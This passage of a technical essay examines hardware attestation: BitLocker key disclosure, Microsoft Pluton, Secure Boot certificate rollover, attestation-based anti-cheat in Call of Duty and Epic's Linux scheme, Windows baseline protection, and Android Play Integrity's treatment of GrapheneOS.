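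Microsoft could comply because it had copies of the recovery keys. A BitLocker recovery key unlocks the disk without the TPM, in case the TPM does not release the disk key, for instance after a repair. Windows can store this recovery key in the owner's Microsoft account, and the normal setup of Windows 11 requires such an account. Anyone who obtains the stored copy and the disk can read the files.

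Attestation played no part in this. An attestation quote contains hashes and counters, from which nobody can derive a disk key. The FBI did not need proof of what software the laptops were running, and nobody had to break into their TPMs.

Microsoft receives about 20 requests for recovery keys a year. HotHardware's *Microsoft Gave BitLocker Encryption Keys To The FBI, Report Claims* explains that in many cases Microsoft cannot help because the user never backed up the key to its servers. If an owner keeps the only copy on paper or a USB drive, Microsoft has no key to hand over, but the owner may lose everything on the disk if that copy goes missing. BitLocker is on by default on many PCs, so many people have a recovery key without having thought about where to keep it.

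### Moving the TPM into the processor

Pluton is a security processor inside the same chip as a PC's main processor, and it can act as the PC's TPM. Microsoft announced it in 2020 with AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, after using the design in the Xbox One console and in Azure Sphere, its system for small internet-connected devices.

With Pluton, the disk key never travels along exposed wiring, which removes a weakness of separate TPMs. When a thief switches on a stolen laptop whose TPM is a separate chip, the startup software is unchanged, so measured boot doesn't stop the TPM from sending the disk key along the motherboard's wiring to the processor. A thief with the right equipment can attach a probe to the wiring and copy the key. BitLocker can require a PIN before the TPM releases the key, but the owner then has to enter it each time the computer starts.

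Many PCs had no such wiring to attack, because manufacturers often save money by using a TPM that consists of code running on an existing Intel or AMD component (mjg59, 2022). Intel's runs on the Management Engine in the chipset, and AMD's runs on a security processor inside the main chip. Anderson suggested in 2003 that the TPM might move into the processor, so this had partly happened before Pluton. Pluton's advantage over these TPMs is that it runs on dedicated hardware, with no other code alongside it.

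Pluton has its own small processor core, memory and random number generator. The core starts from permanent instructions, checks the integrity of Pluton's firmware and then loads it into private memory. The main processor can communicate with Pluton only through a narrow interface, so attacks that extract secrets from the PC's ordinary memory do not reach Pluton's. *Understanding the Microsoft Pluton security processor* (Sakib, 2025) reported that Microsoft had begun rewriting the firmware in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. Such errors accounted for about 70 per cent of the vulnerabilities that Microsoft catalogued in its 2019 research.

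Pluton's hardware differs between manufacturers. Intel provides a dedicated security engine for it, while on Qualcomm's Snapdragon X chips Pluton runs as a set of protected applications on Qualcomm's own security unit. Microsoft supplies and updates the firmware for all versions.

### Updates and the off switch

A PC keeps a copy of Pluton's firmware in flash memory on the motherboard and loads it at power-on. The manufacturer can replace that copy with an ordinary firmware update. Microsoft has added a second update method, in which Windows checks at startup for a newer version from Windows Update and loads it into Pluton.

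mjg59 thought this a considerable gain for security. Some TPMs from the German chipmaker Infineon had produced weak encryption keys, and new firmware could fix them. But Infineon could not send the fix to owners directly. They had to wait for whichever company had made their PC, and for an older model that company might never act.

Pluton accepts only firmware that Microsoft has authorised, and rollback protection stops it from loading old versions with known flaws. An owner can avoid a new version but has no evident way to install her own firmware.

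Whether a PC comes with Pluton turned on depends on its age and manufacturer. Pluton is in AMD's Ryzen processors from the 6000 series onwards, Intel's Core Ultra 200V and Series 3 chips, and recent Snapdragons. Lenovo, the first manufacturer to announce PCs with Pluton, left it off by default on its 2022 ThinkPads but let customers turn it on, as Thurrott's *Lenovo Will Not Enable Microsoft’s Pluton Processor by Default* reported. In 2024 Microsoft announced that Pluton would be on by default in all Copilot+ PCs, its category for computers with hardware for running AI features.

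Owners cannot always turn Pluton off. Microsoft lets manufacturers decide whether the firmware menus offer a choice of TPM. Even where they do, choosing another TPM may leave Pluton running as an additional security processor. Sakib described a planned feature that would let Windows applications keep keys in Pluton on PCs that use a different TPM. Microsoft's original plan also allowed manufacturers to ship PCs with Pluton turned off, but Sakib lists only configurations in which Pluton is the TPM or runs alongside another one. An owner who switches TPMs should first suspend disk encryption, or at least save the recovery key, because the new TPM does not hold the old one's secrets. The owner will also have to set up Windows Hello again.

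The clearest evidence that turning Pluton off can actually disable it comes from a December 2022 test on a ThinkPad Z13. In *Quick update on Pluton and Linux*, mjg59 (2022) found that the default "off" setting hid Pluton from the operating system and that the Windows drivers for it did not load. He could not rule out a hidden way of reactivating it but saw no sign of one in Windows. He tested only one model, so the result doesn't settle what the equivalent setting does on other manufacturers' PCs.

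### Is Pluton a threat to software freedom?

mjg59 is an unusual defender of a Microsoft security chip, since he did much of the work that lets Linux start on PCs with Secure Boot. He argued in January 2022 that worries about Pluton were "understandable but misplaced". When it acts as a TPM, it only responds to requests, as Safford had said of the original chip in 2002, and so cannot block a program by itself. Sakib later confirmed for Microsoft that Pluton does not control which operating system a machine runs.

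He also argued that Microsoft already had easier ways to restrict people. It could change a Windows setting to reject unsigned applications. To keep Linux off new PCs, it could require manufacturers to stop letting users turn off Secure Boot or change its keys. Nor would it need a Pluton update to steal disk keys, because it already writes the operating system that handles them. He wrote that people who distrust Microsoft that much shouldn't run Windows, and that without Windows, Microsoft has no way to push updates to the chip.

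Some readers of OSNews, a technology news site, were unconvinced. One predicted that Microsoft would extract encryption keys for any government that seized a computer. The Guam case shows a simpler way for a government to get the keys, and Microsoft's admission that it often can't help suggests that it was not extracting them from chips. Another reader, Alfman, accepted that Pluton only responds to requests but pointed out that new firmware could change that. He also asked whether owners could replace Microsoft's firmware with an open-source version.

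The reader Headecima objected more broadly that people had tolerated Apple's closed products because they could always fall back on the PC as an open platform. He argued that this alternative would start to disappear if ordinary PC processors also came with one software company's security component. Earlier in the same discussion, a reader called Adurbe had complained that Apple and Samsung had shipped similar chips for years and that people were holding Microsoft to a different standard. Headecima's argument offers a reason for the different standard, which is that people relied on the PC as the open alternative.

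Part of the suspicion came from how little Microsoft had published. In 2022, mjg59 did not know whether Pluton could read the PC's main memory directly, or what Microsoft meant by uses beyond those of a TPM. According to Sakib, Pluton is subject to the same hardware restrictions on memory access as other devices, which partly answers the first question. The second is harder to answer because, when mjg59 turned Pluton on, it appeared to the operating system as a TPM and a second device whose purpose he could not determine. He found no application that used the second device, and it too seemed to do nothing until the operating system sent it a command.

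He also found that existing Linux drivers did not work with Pluton's TPM, because Pluton starts commands in a way that the published specification did not include. Working as a volunteer, he had to study Microsoft's Windows drivers to write a patch, despite the commitment in Microsoft's *Acer Pluton-powered TravelMate devices are here* that Linux would be able to use Pluton like any other TPM. The problem looks more like neglect than an attempt to exclude Linux.

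In the January post, mjg59 also acknowledged that attestation lets a website refuse computers that have not started particular software, but noted that this was possible long before Pluton. In a later addition, he conceded that attestation could in theory threaten free software, because a website could turn people away for using the wrong operating system. He thought this unrealistic because startup measurements vary so much that a strict policy would shut out many legitimate users, and because a user could forward the website's challenge to another computer with approved software and send back that computer's answer. He added that nobody had bothered to use attestation this way, even though most consumer PCs had TPMs.

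That last point is weaker now that some online games check these features before letting people play. The first also has a partial answer, because a service can avoid much of the variation by checking only whether Secure Boot was on or whether one particular security component had loaded. But all of this applies equally to a TPM from any other manufacturer, so mjg59 was right that Pluton gives websites no new power to exclude people. Pluton does change how much of the process one company supplies. An employer that bought everything else from Microsoft could still have a TPM from another company, but on a PC that uses Pluton as its TPM, Microsoft also writes the firmware that signs the statements. An employer may find that convenient, but someone who wants independent evidence of what Windows is doing has one less outside party to rely on.

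### Who can sign boot software

Secure Boot gives Microsoft more direct influence over what software a PC starts. Its keys form a hierarchy (Microsoft, 2025). The PC's manufacturer normally holds the platform key at the top. Below it are key enrolment keys, usually one from Microsoft and sometimes others from the manufacturer. Anyone who holds one of these can change the lists of accepted and revoked boot software. Microsoft's certificates are on nearly every PC, and Microsoft issues the updates to the revocation list.

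Linux therefore normally boots with Microsoft's permission. Developers of a Linux distribution build a small program called a shim, which contains the distribution's certificate. Reviewers from the Linux community check the shim, and Microsoft signs it. The PC's firmware accepts the shim because of Microsoft's signature, and the shim then accepts any bootloader and kernel that the distribution has signed. *Ubuntu 2022v1 secure boot key rotation and friends* (2023) explains that Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, divides its master key among several people, who have to meet to use it.

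So Microsoft approves one small program and does not have to approve every new Linux kernel. It is still a gatekeeper. In *Secure Boot and CA Rollover*, Steve (2026), a Debian developer and shim reviewer, called this very unpopular in some quarters but "just a fact of life". Owners can turn off Secure Boot or add their own certificates on PCs whose firmware allows it. Those options exist only as long as manufacturers provide them, so mjg59's warning about what Microsoft could require of manufacturers applies here.

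### What happened when the certificates ran out

In 2026 the original Microsoft certificates reached the end of their 15 years.

| Certificate issued in 2011 | Expiry date in 2026 | What it signs |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA | 24 June | Changes to the lists of accepted and revoked software |
| Microsoft UEFI CA | 27 June | Linux shims, other non-Windows boot software and startup code on add-in cards |
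| Windows Production PCA | 19 October | The Windows bootloader |

An expired certificate doesn't stop a PC from starting, although the first date prompted some alarming coverage. Notebookcheck's *Windows Secure Boot security deadline arrives today* (2026) described a key expiring "inside billions of motherboards". Under the Secure Boot specification, firmware should ignore expiry dates, so software that Microsoft signed before the expiry should still work unless the firmware has a bug. Microsoft expected PCs without the replacement certificates, issued in 2023, to start normally and receive ordinary Windows updates, but to miss new protection for the earliest stage of startup, including new revocations.

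The changeover caused more trouble for Linux than the dates did. Some new PCs accept only the 2023 certificates and reject older Linux shims. According to AlmaLinux's *UEFI Secure Boot*, older PCs that haven't received those certificates will reject any shim that carries only the new signature. A distribution might have to publish two versions of its installer and explain which one each user needs.

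Steve blamed Microsoft for leaving the change so late. A common rule is to begin replacing a certificate halfway through its life, which here would have been around the end of 2018. Microsoft created the new keys in 2023 and did not begin signing shims with them until October 2025, eight months before the old certificate expired. In the meantime it offered to sign each shim with both keys, and Steve planned to combine the two signatures in a single file for Debian. Developers from various distributions had found no problems in early tests of a Fedora shim signed this way. But five weeks before the deadline, few other distributions had sent in new shims, so Steve wrote the post to hurry them up.

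Microsoft could not complete the change alone, either. Edge (2025) warned in *Linux and Secure Boot certificate expiration* that some PCs would need a firmware update that their manufacturer might never release. In the Fedora forum thread *What you need to know about the Microsoft Secure Boot certificate expiration*, a user showed an Asus PC for which the update tool found no new enrolment key. Such a PC will keep starting every program it accepts today, because Microsoft's new revocations won't reach it. Its owner will be exposed if someone later finds a dangerous flaw in one of those programs, but Microsoft also loses the ability to block software the PC already accepts.

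## Online games and Windows baseline protection

By 2025 many home PCs could produce a TPM quote, but hardly any service requested one. Multiplayer shooting games became an early exception because their publishers have good reason to distrust some of their customers. A player's PC needs the opponents' positions to draw the scene. A cheat program can read those positions and show enemies through walls, or it can take over the aiming. The owner installs the cheat on purpose, so security software that guards owners against intruders doesn't help.

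Epic Games' *Awesome Gaming on Linux Without Cheating* (2026) describes a billion-dollar market in which sellers offer cheats by subscription and update them often, so customers need little technical skill. Epic publishes Fortnite and supplies Easy Anti-Cheat, a protection system that other companies build into their games. Epic argues that cheating can drive away so many players that a game is no longer worth running.

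On Windows, Epic relies heavily on a driver that runs in the kernel while a game is open. A cheat that loads before Windows may be able to hide from this driver. Secure Boot blocks such cheats, and the TPM's record lets anti-cheat software check what ran at startup without running at startup itself. This is a fair argument for attestation, since the alternative may be a game company's program that starts whenever the computer does.

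### Call of Duty makes attestation a condition

Activision, which publishes Call of Duty, began checking players' PCs for a TPM 2.0 and Secure Boot in August 2025. In October it made both compulsory for the public test, or beta, of its next game, Black Ops 7. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* for the beta describes a plan to have Microsoft's Azure servers validate the settings remotely, because someone who has tampered with a PC can fake the result of a check that runs only on that PC.

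The game came out on 14 November 2025, and Activision's *Ready for Launch* confirmed that PC players needed both features. The remote check seems to have arrived in stages. Activision had promised the check for launch but later gave February 2026 as the date for the "expanded" version, when it opened ranked play, the game's main competitive mode.

The method resembles the checks that employers run on company laptops. Azure Attestation is again the verifier, but the relying party is now a game publisher, and the computer belongs to the customer. Microsoft bought Activision in 2023, so one company owns the operating system, the verifier and the service that acts on the result.

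In June 2026 Activision extended the consequences of failing attestation to most of the game. According to its *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* for Season 04, players whose PCs fail go into a separate matchmaking pool, without console players or anyone whose PC has passed. They can play only Nuketown 24/7 in Black Ops 7 and Battle Royale Casual in Warzone, the series' free game. Activision explained that few players fail, and that spreading them over more modes would make matches hard to fill.

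For a PC with no TPM or with Secure Boot off, this is milder than the launch rule, which shut it out completely. But a PC with both features on can now also lose access to most of the game if something goes wrong when Microsoft's servers check it.

### Honest players who fail

Activision acknowledged that some PCs fail attestation because of faulty hardware or firmware, without any tampering by the player. It warned that versions 3.x.0.x of AMD's TPM firmware can return an error during attestation, which a system firmware update fixes. At the time of the beta, some motherboard makers were still finishing the updates that remote attestation needed.

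Activision published instructions for the ten makes of motherboard most common among its players, but disclaimed responsibility for any damage to their PCs. It also reports faults to manufacturers and requests fixes, which "ultimately come from manufacturers". If the manufacturer no longer supports a player's motherboard, the player may therefore have to buy new hardware.

The rule also affects people whose own PCs pass, because the whole party fails if one member does. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 per cent of honest players' PCs fail because of faults. A party of four honest players, all on PCs, would fail about 7.8 per cent of the time (1 − 0.98⁴). This puts social pressure on the friend with the failing PC, who has to fix it, replace it or stop playing with the others.

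Techopedia's *Call of Duty's Big Anti-Cheat Battle* notes that the requirements are harder on people with Windows 10 or unusual older PCs and exclude handhelds such as Valve's Steam Deck. It still describes the separate pool as a possible compromise, because Activision can restrict players who fail the requirements without treating them all as cheats. The compromise would be more generous if that pool offered most of the game.

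### Has it reduced cheating?

Activision said that nearly 99 per cent of beta matches were free of cheats and that its systems took a median of under three matches to detect a cheater. The first figure can account only for cheating that Activision noticed. Both figures predate the remote check, and the company was also introducing new machine-learning detection at the time, so they don't show how much attestation has achieved or how much the TPM and Secure Boot contributed.

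GamesRadar+'s *Call of Duty* quoted an Activision statement from July 2026 that it had banned more than 293,000 accounts by the end of June, although the article's headline gives 263,000. Either number is hard to interpret as evidence for attestation, because a ban usually means that a cheater got into the game before Activision caught them. Better screening before players join could reduce bans, while better detection during play could increase them. One persistent cheater may also lose several accounts.

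A boot measurement can't detect some kinds of cheating. Devices such as the Cronus Zen sit between the player's controller and the game and alter the player's input. Activision looks for these by analysing how people play, and says that nearly two-thirds of the players it suspended for using them had stopped when they came back.

In June 2026 people online claimed to have found a way round the upgraded protection. Activision replied that Microsoft had already fixed the vulnerability and that Azure Attestation was still a key part of the system, according to Techopedia, which cited the gaming site PCGamesN. The reply implies that the flaw was real. It also suggests that much of the system is outside Activision's control, since Microsoft had to fix this flaw and hardware makers have to fix the faults that lock out honest players.

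### Epic's list of accepted keys

Schoen predicted in 2003 that game publishers would use attestation against cheats and might shut out independent versions of their games. Call of Duty does use attestation against cheats. Epic's plan for Linux would create a problem similar to the second one Schoen described, by shutting out independent versions of the operating system rather than of the game.

Easy Anti-Cheat has worked with Linux games since 2014 and, since 2021, with Windows games that run on Linux through compatibility software such as Proton. Each developer chooses whether to allow its Windows games to run this way, and many have declined because the protection on Linux was weaker. Epic gives the same reason for keeping Fortnite off Linux. On 14 October 2026, Epic announced a replacement, Easy Anti-Cheat Linux v2, which it will test in Fortnite before offering it to other developers.

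The new version is a background service that runs only while a protected game is open and doesn't add a driver to the kernel. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets the kernel run small monitoring programs. A modified kernel can hide cheats by giving these programs false information, so Epic requires the PC to prove which kernel it started.

A PC needs a TPM 2.0, Secure Boot and a boot process that records its measurements. The kernel must run in a "lockdown" mode that prevents even the administrator from altering it. Except on handhelds, Epic also requires an IOMMU, hardware that can stop add-in cards from reading the game's memory. *CachyOS adds Easy Anti-Cheat Linux v2 support with a signed kernel* (Rob, 2026) also lists the security hooks for eBPF, which must be switched on, and kexec, a way of starting a new kernel without a full restart, which must be switched off.

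The signature rule limits what owners can run more than any other rule. The kernel and any separately distributed driver, such as Nvidia's, must be signed with a "well-known" key. Epic keeps the list of these keys, at least initially, and invites Linux distribution maintainers to apply. It hopes to make the list open source and accept proposed additions. That would let outsiders see whom Epic had admitted, but adding keys to a copy of the list wouldn't help a player unless Epic's servers accepted them too.

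A list of keys also avoids the problem that mjg59 raised in 2022, that startup measurements vary. Once Epic accepts a distribution's key, that distribution can release a new kernel every week without asking Epic again.

### What happens to people who build their own kernel

A Linux user might compile her own kernel to make her sound card work. She adds her own key to the PC's firmware and signs the kernel with it. Secure Boot accepts the kernel, and the PC starts normally. But the TPM records that the computer used her key, which is not on Epic's list, so the game won't start. She can still run the kernel, but she can't play the game while she does, even if her change has nothing to do with games.

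Epic has a sound technical reason for this: it cannot tell from a signature whether a private change is harmless, and if it accepted any key an owner had added, cheat sellers could tell their customers to add one too. But Epic also says that an organisation must have built any separate driver a player uses, so a driver written by an individual doesn't seem to qualify, even if the work is careful and the code is published. Anderson expected modified versions of free operating systems to lose access to protected services, and Epic's policy matches that fairly closely.

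CachyOS, a Linux distribution popular for its custom kernels, found a partial solution in November 2026. It offers a second, signed kernel in the startup menu. Players can restart into that kernel for a protected game and go back to their usual one afterwards. Lockdown stops players from using drivers they have compiled themselves, so CachyOS also supplies signed versions of several common drivers, including Nvidia's.

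With this, the owner has to restart the computer instead of giving up her kernel. She still depends on two other parties. As Rob points out, the CachyOS kernel won't pass until Epic adds the distribution's key, and each game's publisher also has to turn on Linux support. If she has Windows on the same machine, she may also have to enter a BitLocker recovery key because of the new Secure Boot keys.

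Larger distributions should find this easier, since many already sign their kernels, and Epic planned a public discussion with the leader of the Fedora project. Smaller ones have to meet Epic's conditions and persuade it to add their keys. Schroth (2026), in *Fortnite is coming to Linux via Easy Anti-Cheat Linux v2*, reported that Epic did not yet support even the Steam Deck, a gaming device that runs Linux. Rob attributes this to missing firmware features.

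Some Linux players could also lose access to games they already have. Developers that allow the older Linux version of Easy Anti-Cheat can keep it or move to the new one. If they move, people who now play on kernels they built themselves would have to use an approved kernel or stop playing.

Epic presents the scheme as a near-term measure. In the long run it would prefer an operating system that prevents tampering with a game while keeping the player's data away from the game company and its anti-cheat software. Microsoft intended something similar for Palladium's protected agents. Epic admits that earlier attempts, including some that used virtual machines, have not caught on. Even if one did, a game server would presumably still require proof that a player's PC was using it.

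### The $20 objection

The day after Epic's announcement, Matthew Garrett (mjg59) published *Epic's EAC2 v2 seems fairly easily bypassable* (2026). He accepted that the scheme works if the measurements are real, but doubted that Epic could be sure of that on a home PC. A manufacturer's certificate proves that a TPM is genuine, but not which PC it is in. An employer can record which TPM is in each laptop it hands out, but a game publisher never sees its customers' computers and has no such record. A determined owner can therefore present a false state for about $20.

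Garrett conceded that this may not matter much in practice. He would be somewhat surprised if cheaters refused to spend $20, but he didn't rule it out. If other detection on the game's servers catches a cheater, the publisher can also block that TPM, forcing the cheater to get another. He thought that might discourage enough people to make the scheme worthwhile, though he found it technically unimpressive.

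The method probably deters more people than its price alone would, because it also takes some effort and knowledge. But that extra deterrent may not last, since Epic itself describes a market that sells cheating tools to people with little skill. Garrett was writing about Epic's scheme, but his point about TPMs applies to home PCs generally, so it is relevant to Call of Duty as well.

His objection is awkward for both sides of the wider argument. Publishers may turn away honest people with unusual PCs while some paying cheaters get through. The weakness is little comfort to critics, because although the woman with the custom kernel could in principle use it too, she would look just like a cheater to the publisher and would risk losing her account.

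### One answer for every app

Activision and Epic each had to set up their own check, but Microsoft is now building a general one into Windows, called Windows baseline protection. Microsoft announced it on 17 November 2026 in *A verifiable security state with Windows baseline protection*. Members of the Windows Insider Program, who test early versions of Windows, can use it now, and Microsoft plans a general release in 2027.

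The first version has eight requirements, all of them already available in Windows 11.

| Requirement | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Security processor | Protects sensitive data with dedicated hardware |
| Secure Boot | Stops malicious software from loading at startup |
| Virtualization-based security | Isolates critical processes from the rest of Windows |
| Memory integrity | Keeps malicious code out of protected parts of Windows |
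| Signed drivers only | Blocks unsigned drivers |
| Windows-certified drivers | Blocks drivers that don't meet Microsoft's signing rules for hardware |
| Kernel debugger protection | Prevents debugging tools from bypassing Windows' protections |
| Vulnerable driver protection | Blocks drivers with known weaknesses |

Windows evaluates the whole list at startup, using measurements from the security processor. It returns true if the PC meets all eight requirements and false if it misses any. Turning off any of the protections requires a restart, so an app can check once and rely on the result until the next restart.

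Apps can get the result as a true or false answer, a list of the requirements that the PC doesn't meet, or, when they need stronger evidence, a signed token backed by the security processor. The app passes the token to a server, which checks it without trusting the PC's own report. The token is a form of remote attestation that gives developers Microsoft's standard summary instead of a log that each of them would have to interpret.

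### Microsoft's case

Microsoft first argues that the present system is confusing. The eight protections are separate settings, often configured differently from one PC to the next, and even administrators can struggle to tell which are on. Under the new system, home users can see the overall result and anything missing in the Settings app. One button turns on whatever protections Windows can enable by itself and restarts the PC. People whose PCs fail can therefore learn why, which a game's error message may not tell them.

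Microsoft also links the feature to a promise about consent. Thurrott's *Microsoft Announces Windows Baseline Security Mode and User Transparency and Consent* reported in February that the company wanted apps to behave transparently and users to be able to reverse their decisions. Microsoft said Windows must "remain an open platform and be secure by default".

The security case is reasonable too. Four of the eight requirements concern drivers or tools that can interfere with the kernel, where malicious code can do the most harm. None concerns ordinary applications, so a PC can pass while running almost any program, including one its owner wrote. The plain answer also discloses less than a full boot log does.

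### The worry about cheap refusals

*Windows 11's New Security Check Could Let Game Makers Block Your PC* (Killian, 2026) emphasizes that games could refuse to run. *Windows 11 will soon grade your PC's security* (TechSpot, 2026) explains why such refusals may become more common. Until now, a developer that wanted to vet its customers' PCs had to build a check, as the makers of Battlefield 6 did when they required Secure Boot. Baseline protection lets any Windows app get the result of a ready-made check, and the app's developer decides whether it shows a warning or refuses to run.

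Under Microsoft's promise of consent, owners can choose whether to turn on the eight protections, but not what an app does when one is off. Schoen made much the same point in reply to Palladium's defenders.

Owners can fail the check for ordinary reasons. TechSpot reports that Microsoft suggested in 2022 that players turn off memory integrity to make games run faster, and Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft will expand Windows 11 Memory Integrity feature to more PCs* confirms that it slows games on some systems. Windows began turning the feature on automatically in October 2026 but leaves it off if the owner disabled it by hand, so people who followed Microsoft's advice will fail. People who turned off Secure Boot to install Linux alongside Windows will also fail.

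No company has yet announced that it will refuse PCs that fail the new check, but Adobe, Battle.net (a game launcher), 1Password (a password manager) and Schoolyear (which makes exam software) are already testing it. Schoolyear has the clearest use for it, checking a student's PC before an exam begins. Students can't switch to a rival app for an exam, so a school that made the check compulsory would need another computer ready for anyone whose own PC failed.

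Developers have a commercial reason not to refuse PCs, since each one may belong to a paying customer, but that reason weakens as more PCs pass. A service with five million users would turn away a million if 20 per cent of PCs failed, but only 100,000 if 2 per cent did. Activision gave the small number of failing players as its reason for offering them so few modes in Call of Duty. Microsoft's efforts to help people pass could likewise reduce the sales developers lose by excluding those who can't or won't.

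Microsoft calls the first version of the requirements a "floor" and intends to add criteria as threats develop, so a PC that passes in 2027 could fail later even if its owner has changed nothing. It has promised to explain separately how it will add them. Each version will have its own number, which should let developers keep accepting an older one. But Microsoft will write the new versions, and it has already shown with Windows 11 that it is willing to exclude working PCs when it raises a security standard. A later version that covered ordinary applications as well as drivers would give developers a say over much more of what people run.

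## Device checks on phones and the web

Windows baseline protection will give PC developers a ready-made check that any app can request, as Android developers have had for years. Google introduced its first version, SafetyNet, in 2017 and began replacing it with the Play Integrity API in 2022, according to MacDonald and Herwig in *AttestLens*. (An API is a set of commands that one piece of software offers to others.) Phones are therefore a good place to see what happens once attestation is easy to use.

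### How Play Integrity works

Suppose a customer uses her bank's Android app to send £200 to a friend. The app computes a hash of the payee and the amount, and asks Google Play on the phone for a verdict tied to that hash. Google's software gathers evidence about the phone and the app and sends it to Google's servers, which return a signed and encrypted token. The app forwards the token to the bank. The bank's server checks that the hash matches the payment, so nobody can reuse the token for a different payment, and then decides what to do.

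Google is the verifier here, and the bank is the relying party. According to Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API*, the verdicts cover whether the app is an unmodified copy that Google Play recognises, whether the customer got it from Google Play, and whether the phone is a genuine, certified Android device. Certified devices have passed the tests Google requires before a manufacturer can include Google's apps.

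A phone can earn up to three labels for its condition, from weakest to strongest: "basic", "device" and "strong". On Android 13 and later, the device label requires hardware-backed evidence, and the strong label also requires a security update within the past year. On older versions, the strong label doesn't require a recent update, and a phone whose hardware can't attest can earn the device label through software checks alone. Google estimates in *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* that the update rule cut strong results by about 14.5 per cent. Some phones presumably lost the label only because their manufacturers had stopped sending updates.

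Google leaves the decision to the bank. It advises developers to collect verdicts for a while before acting on them, and to consider responses between acceptance and refusal, such as a lower limit or an extra check. But a bank can still refuse every phone without the device label. It can't tell from a missing label whether malware has taken over the phone or the owner has installed another operating system.

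Apple's equivalent of Play Integrity is App Attest, which lets an iPhone app prove to its own server that it is a genuine copy running on genuine Apple hardware. Play Integrity causes more conflict because Android's source code is open, so other people can build rival versions, which Play Integrity can exclude.

### Letting the app choose the operating system

Android also has a hardware attestation system that apps can use without Play Integrity. The app asks the phone's protected hardware to create a key pair. The hardware issues a certificate for the new key that records which operating system started and how recent its security updates are. A chain of certificates links this certificate to a Google root key. The app's server checks each signature and looks up each certificate on Google's revocation list.

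A valid certificate chain shows that the key is in hardware that "Google believes to be secure", according to Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*. The certificate also contains a fingerprint of the key that signed the operating system, and the app's developer can decide which fingerprints to accept.

GrapheneOS, a security-focused operating system built from Android's open-source code, publishes its fingerprints for 21 of Google's Pixel devices and asks developers to accept them. A bank that did so would know that it was dealing with a genuine Pixel, an unmodified copy of GrapheneOS and the bank's own app. Play Integrity's strong label uses the same hardware evidence, but before giving the bank an answer, Google applies its own rules about operating systems, which exclude GrapheneOS.

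The direct method gives the bank more work. It has to add fingerprints when GrapheneOS supports a new phone, and it needs a fallback for cheap phones whose hardware attestation is faulty. Its server must also read the right part of the certificate chain, because an attacker can add a false statement to the end of a genuine chain. In February 2026 Google began moving newer phones to a new root key, so a server that recognised only the old key would have started rejecting good phones.

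A large bank could do all this, but few of its customers would benefit. Schoen foresaw this problem for platforms with few users. GrapheneOS has done much of the work itself, but its users still depend on each app's developer to support it.

Owners need approval under hardware attestation, too. If a GrapheneOS user changes the source code and signs her own version, the phone will report her key, which isn't on the bank's list. She is in the same position as the Linux player who compiled her own kernel, and Android has no owner override.

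### GrapheneOS's case and Google's

In its May 2026 thread *Apple and Google are gradually expanding their use of hardware-based attestation*, GrapheneOS argued that these checks mainly protect a duopoly. It pointed out that Play Integrity accepts phones that have had no security updates for ten years but refuses GrapheneOS, which it considers far more secure than anything Google permits. It attributed the refusal to licensing. GrapheneOS does not license Google's package of apps and services, and Google's terms for certified phones include bundling Chrome. Android Authority's *GrapheneOS says Google is making life harder for rival operating systems* (2026) reported on 10 May that neither Google nor Apple had publicly responded.

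The comparison with unpatched phones is fair for apps that require only the device label. It is less fair for apps that require the strong label, which an outdated phone with Android 13 or later cannot get. But those apps also reject a fully updated GrapheneOS phone, so concern about missing updates can't explain why GrapheneOS is excluded. Google's motive is harder to establish, because a company has an ordinary reason to vouch only for systems it has tested, even if the policy also hurts its competitors.

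Google defends these checks as a way to prevent fraud. A criminal can run thousands of copies of an app on emulators, programs that imitate phones, to create fake accounts or test stolen cards. Requiring real hardware makes this more expensive. Elliott and Lynch (2025), product managers at Google, wrote that apps using Play Integrity features have 80 per cent less unauthorised use on average than other apps, and named Uber, TikTok and Stripe among the companies that use the service.

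That figure compares developers who chose the service with developers who didn't, and the first group probably takes more care in other ways. MacDonald and Herwig found that most apps that call Play Integrity also use other defences, so Play Integrity can't account for the whole difference.

Google has also made the check harder to bypass. 9to5Google (2024) reported that the check would rely more on hardware-backed evidence, which would reduce the device signals Google's servers had to collect by about 90 per cent and speed up verdicts by as much as 80 per cent. Collecting less data improves privacy for people whose phones pass, but it doesn't help people whose operating system Google won't accept.

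### How well the checks hold

GrapheneOS and Google agree that people bypass these checks. According to GrapheneOS, software can fake the device label until enough people use the method for Google to notice and block it. Faking the strong label requires a key leaked from a phone's protected hardware, and such keys are for sale. GrapheneOS also says the workarounds are getting harder and don't last as long as they used to.

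Google acknowledges the leaks and typically revokes a leaked key within several days of finding it, although it may wait if revocation would affect many phones. Phones that launch with Android 16 get their attestation keys after manufacture, so Google can revoke one phone's key without affecting other phones. An app that uses hardware attestation directly can also record the key of the phone linked to an account and require the same key later, so keys leaked from other phones can't be used against that account.

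Abusers can also defeat device checks without a leaked key. Google warns that they commonly obtain valid verdicts from real phones and pass them to bots running elsewhere. In 2022, mjg59 suggested that a PC owner could do much the same. Google therefore lets an app see roughly how many verdicts a phone has requested for that app in the past hour. This count can expose a phone that serves many bots, but not someone who uses another phone's verdict once a week.

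Independent research has focused more on how developers use the checks than on how well they resist attack. MacDonald and Herwig searched the code of 125,421 Android apps, downloaded in April 2025, for traces of SafetyNet or Play Integrity. About 90 per cent had neither. They found Play Integrity in 9.3 per cent of apps with at least a million downloads, 2.5 per cent of banking apps and 2 per cent of government apps.

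Among the banking apps with any such check, 75.8 per cent had only SafetyNet, which Google had shut down that January. MacDonald and Herwig infer that these apps either never used SafetyNet to protect anything essential or let customers through when it fails. In both cases it added little security. They also cite earlier research on apps that verified SafetyNet's result on the phone instead of on a server, which let attackers bypass the check.

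A GrapheneOS user can't tell from these percentages whether her own bank will refuse her. The study counted any app with "bank" in its package name as a banking app, and included apps that nobody had updated for years. An app can also contain Play Integrity code without turning anyone away. The code is often in a component from another company, such as Google's login library, and mainly protects that company's servers. Still, the study suggests that refusal is far from universal, and GrapheneOS users' main problem may be the few apps they can't replace.

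### What governments require

Government apps are among the hardest to replace. GrapheneOS accuses the EU of "leading the charge" in requiring device checks for payments, identity and age verification, though the official documents on age verification and identity are more mixed.

The EU has published open-source code for an age-verification app that member states can adapt. An issuer checks a person's age and gives her phone a batch of signed proofs, each stating only that she is over 18. The recommended batch is 30 single-use proofs, valid for at most three months. In July 2025 a Reddit user noticed that the developers planned to check phones with Play Integrity and App Attest. Scytales, the company developing the app, replied that Play Integrity was only one of several possible methods, as Biometric Update's *EU Age Verification app integrity checks won’t depend on Google, Apple* reported.

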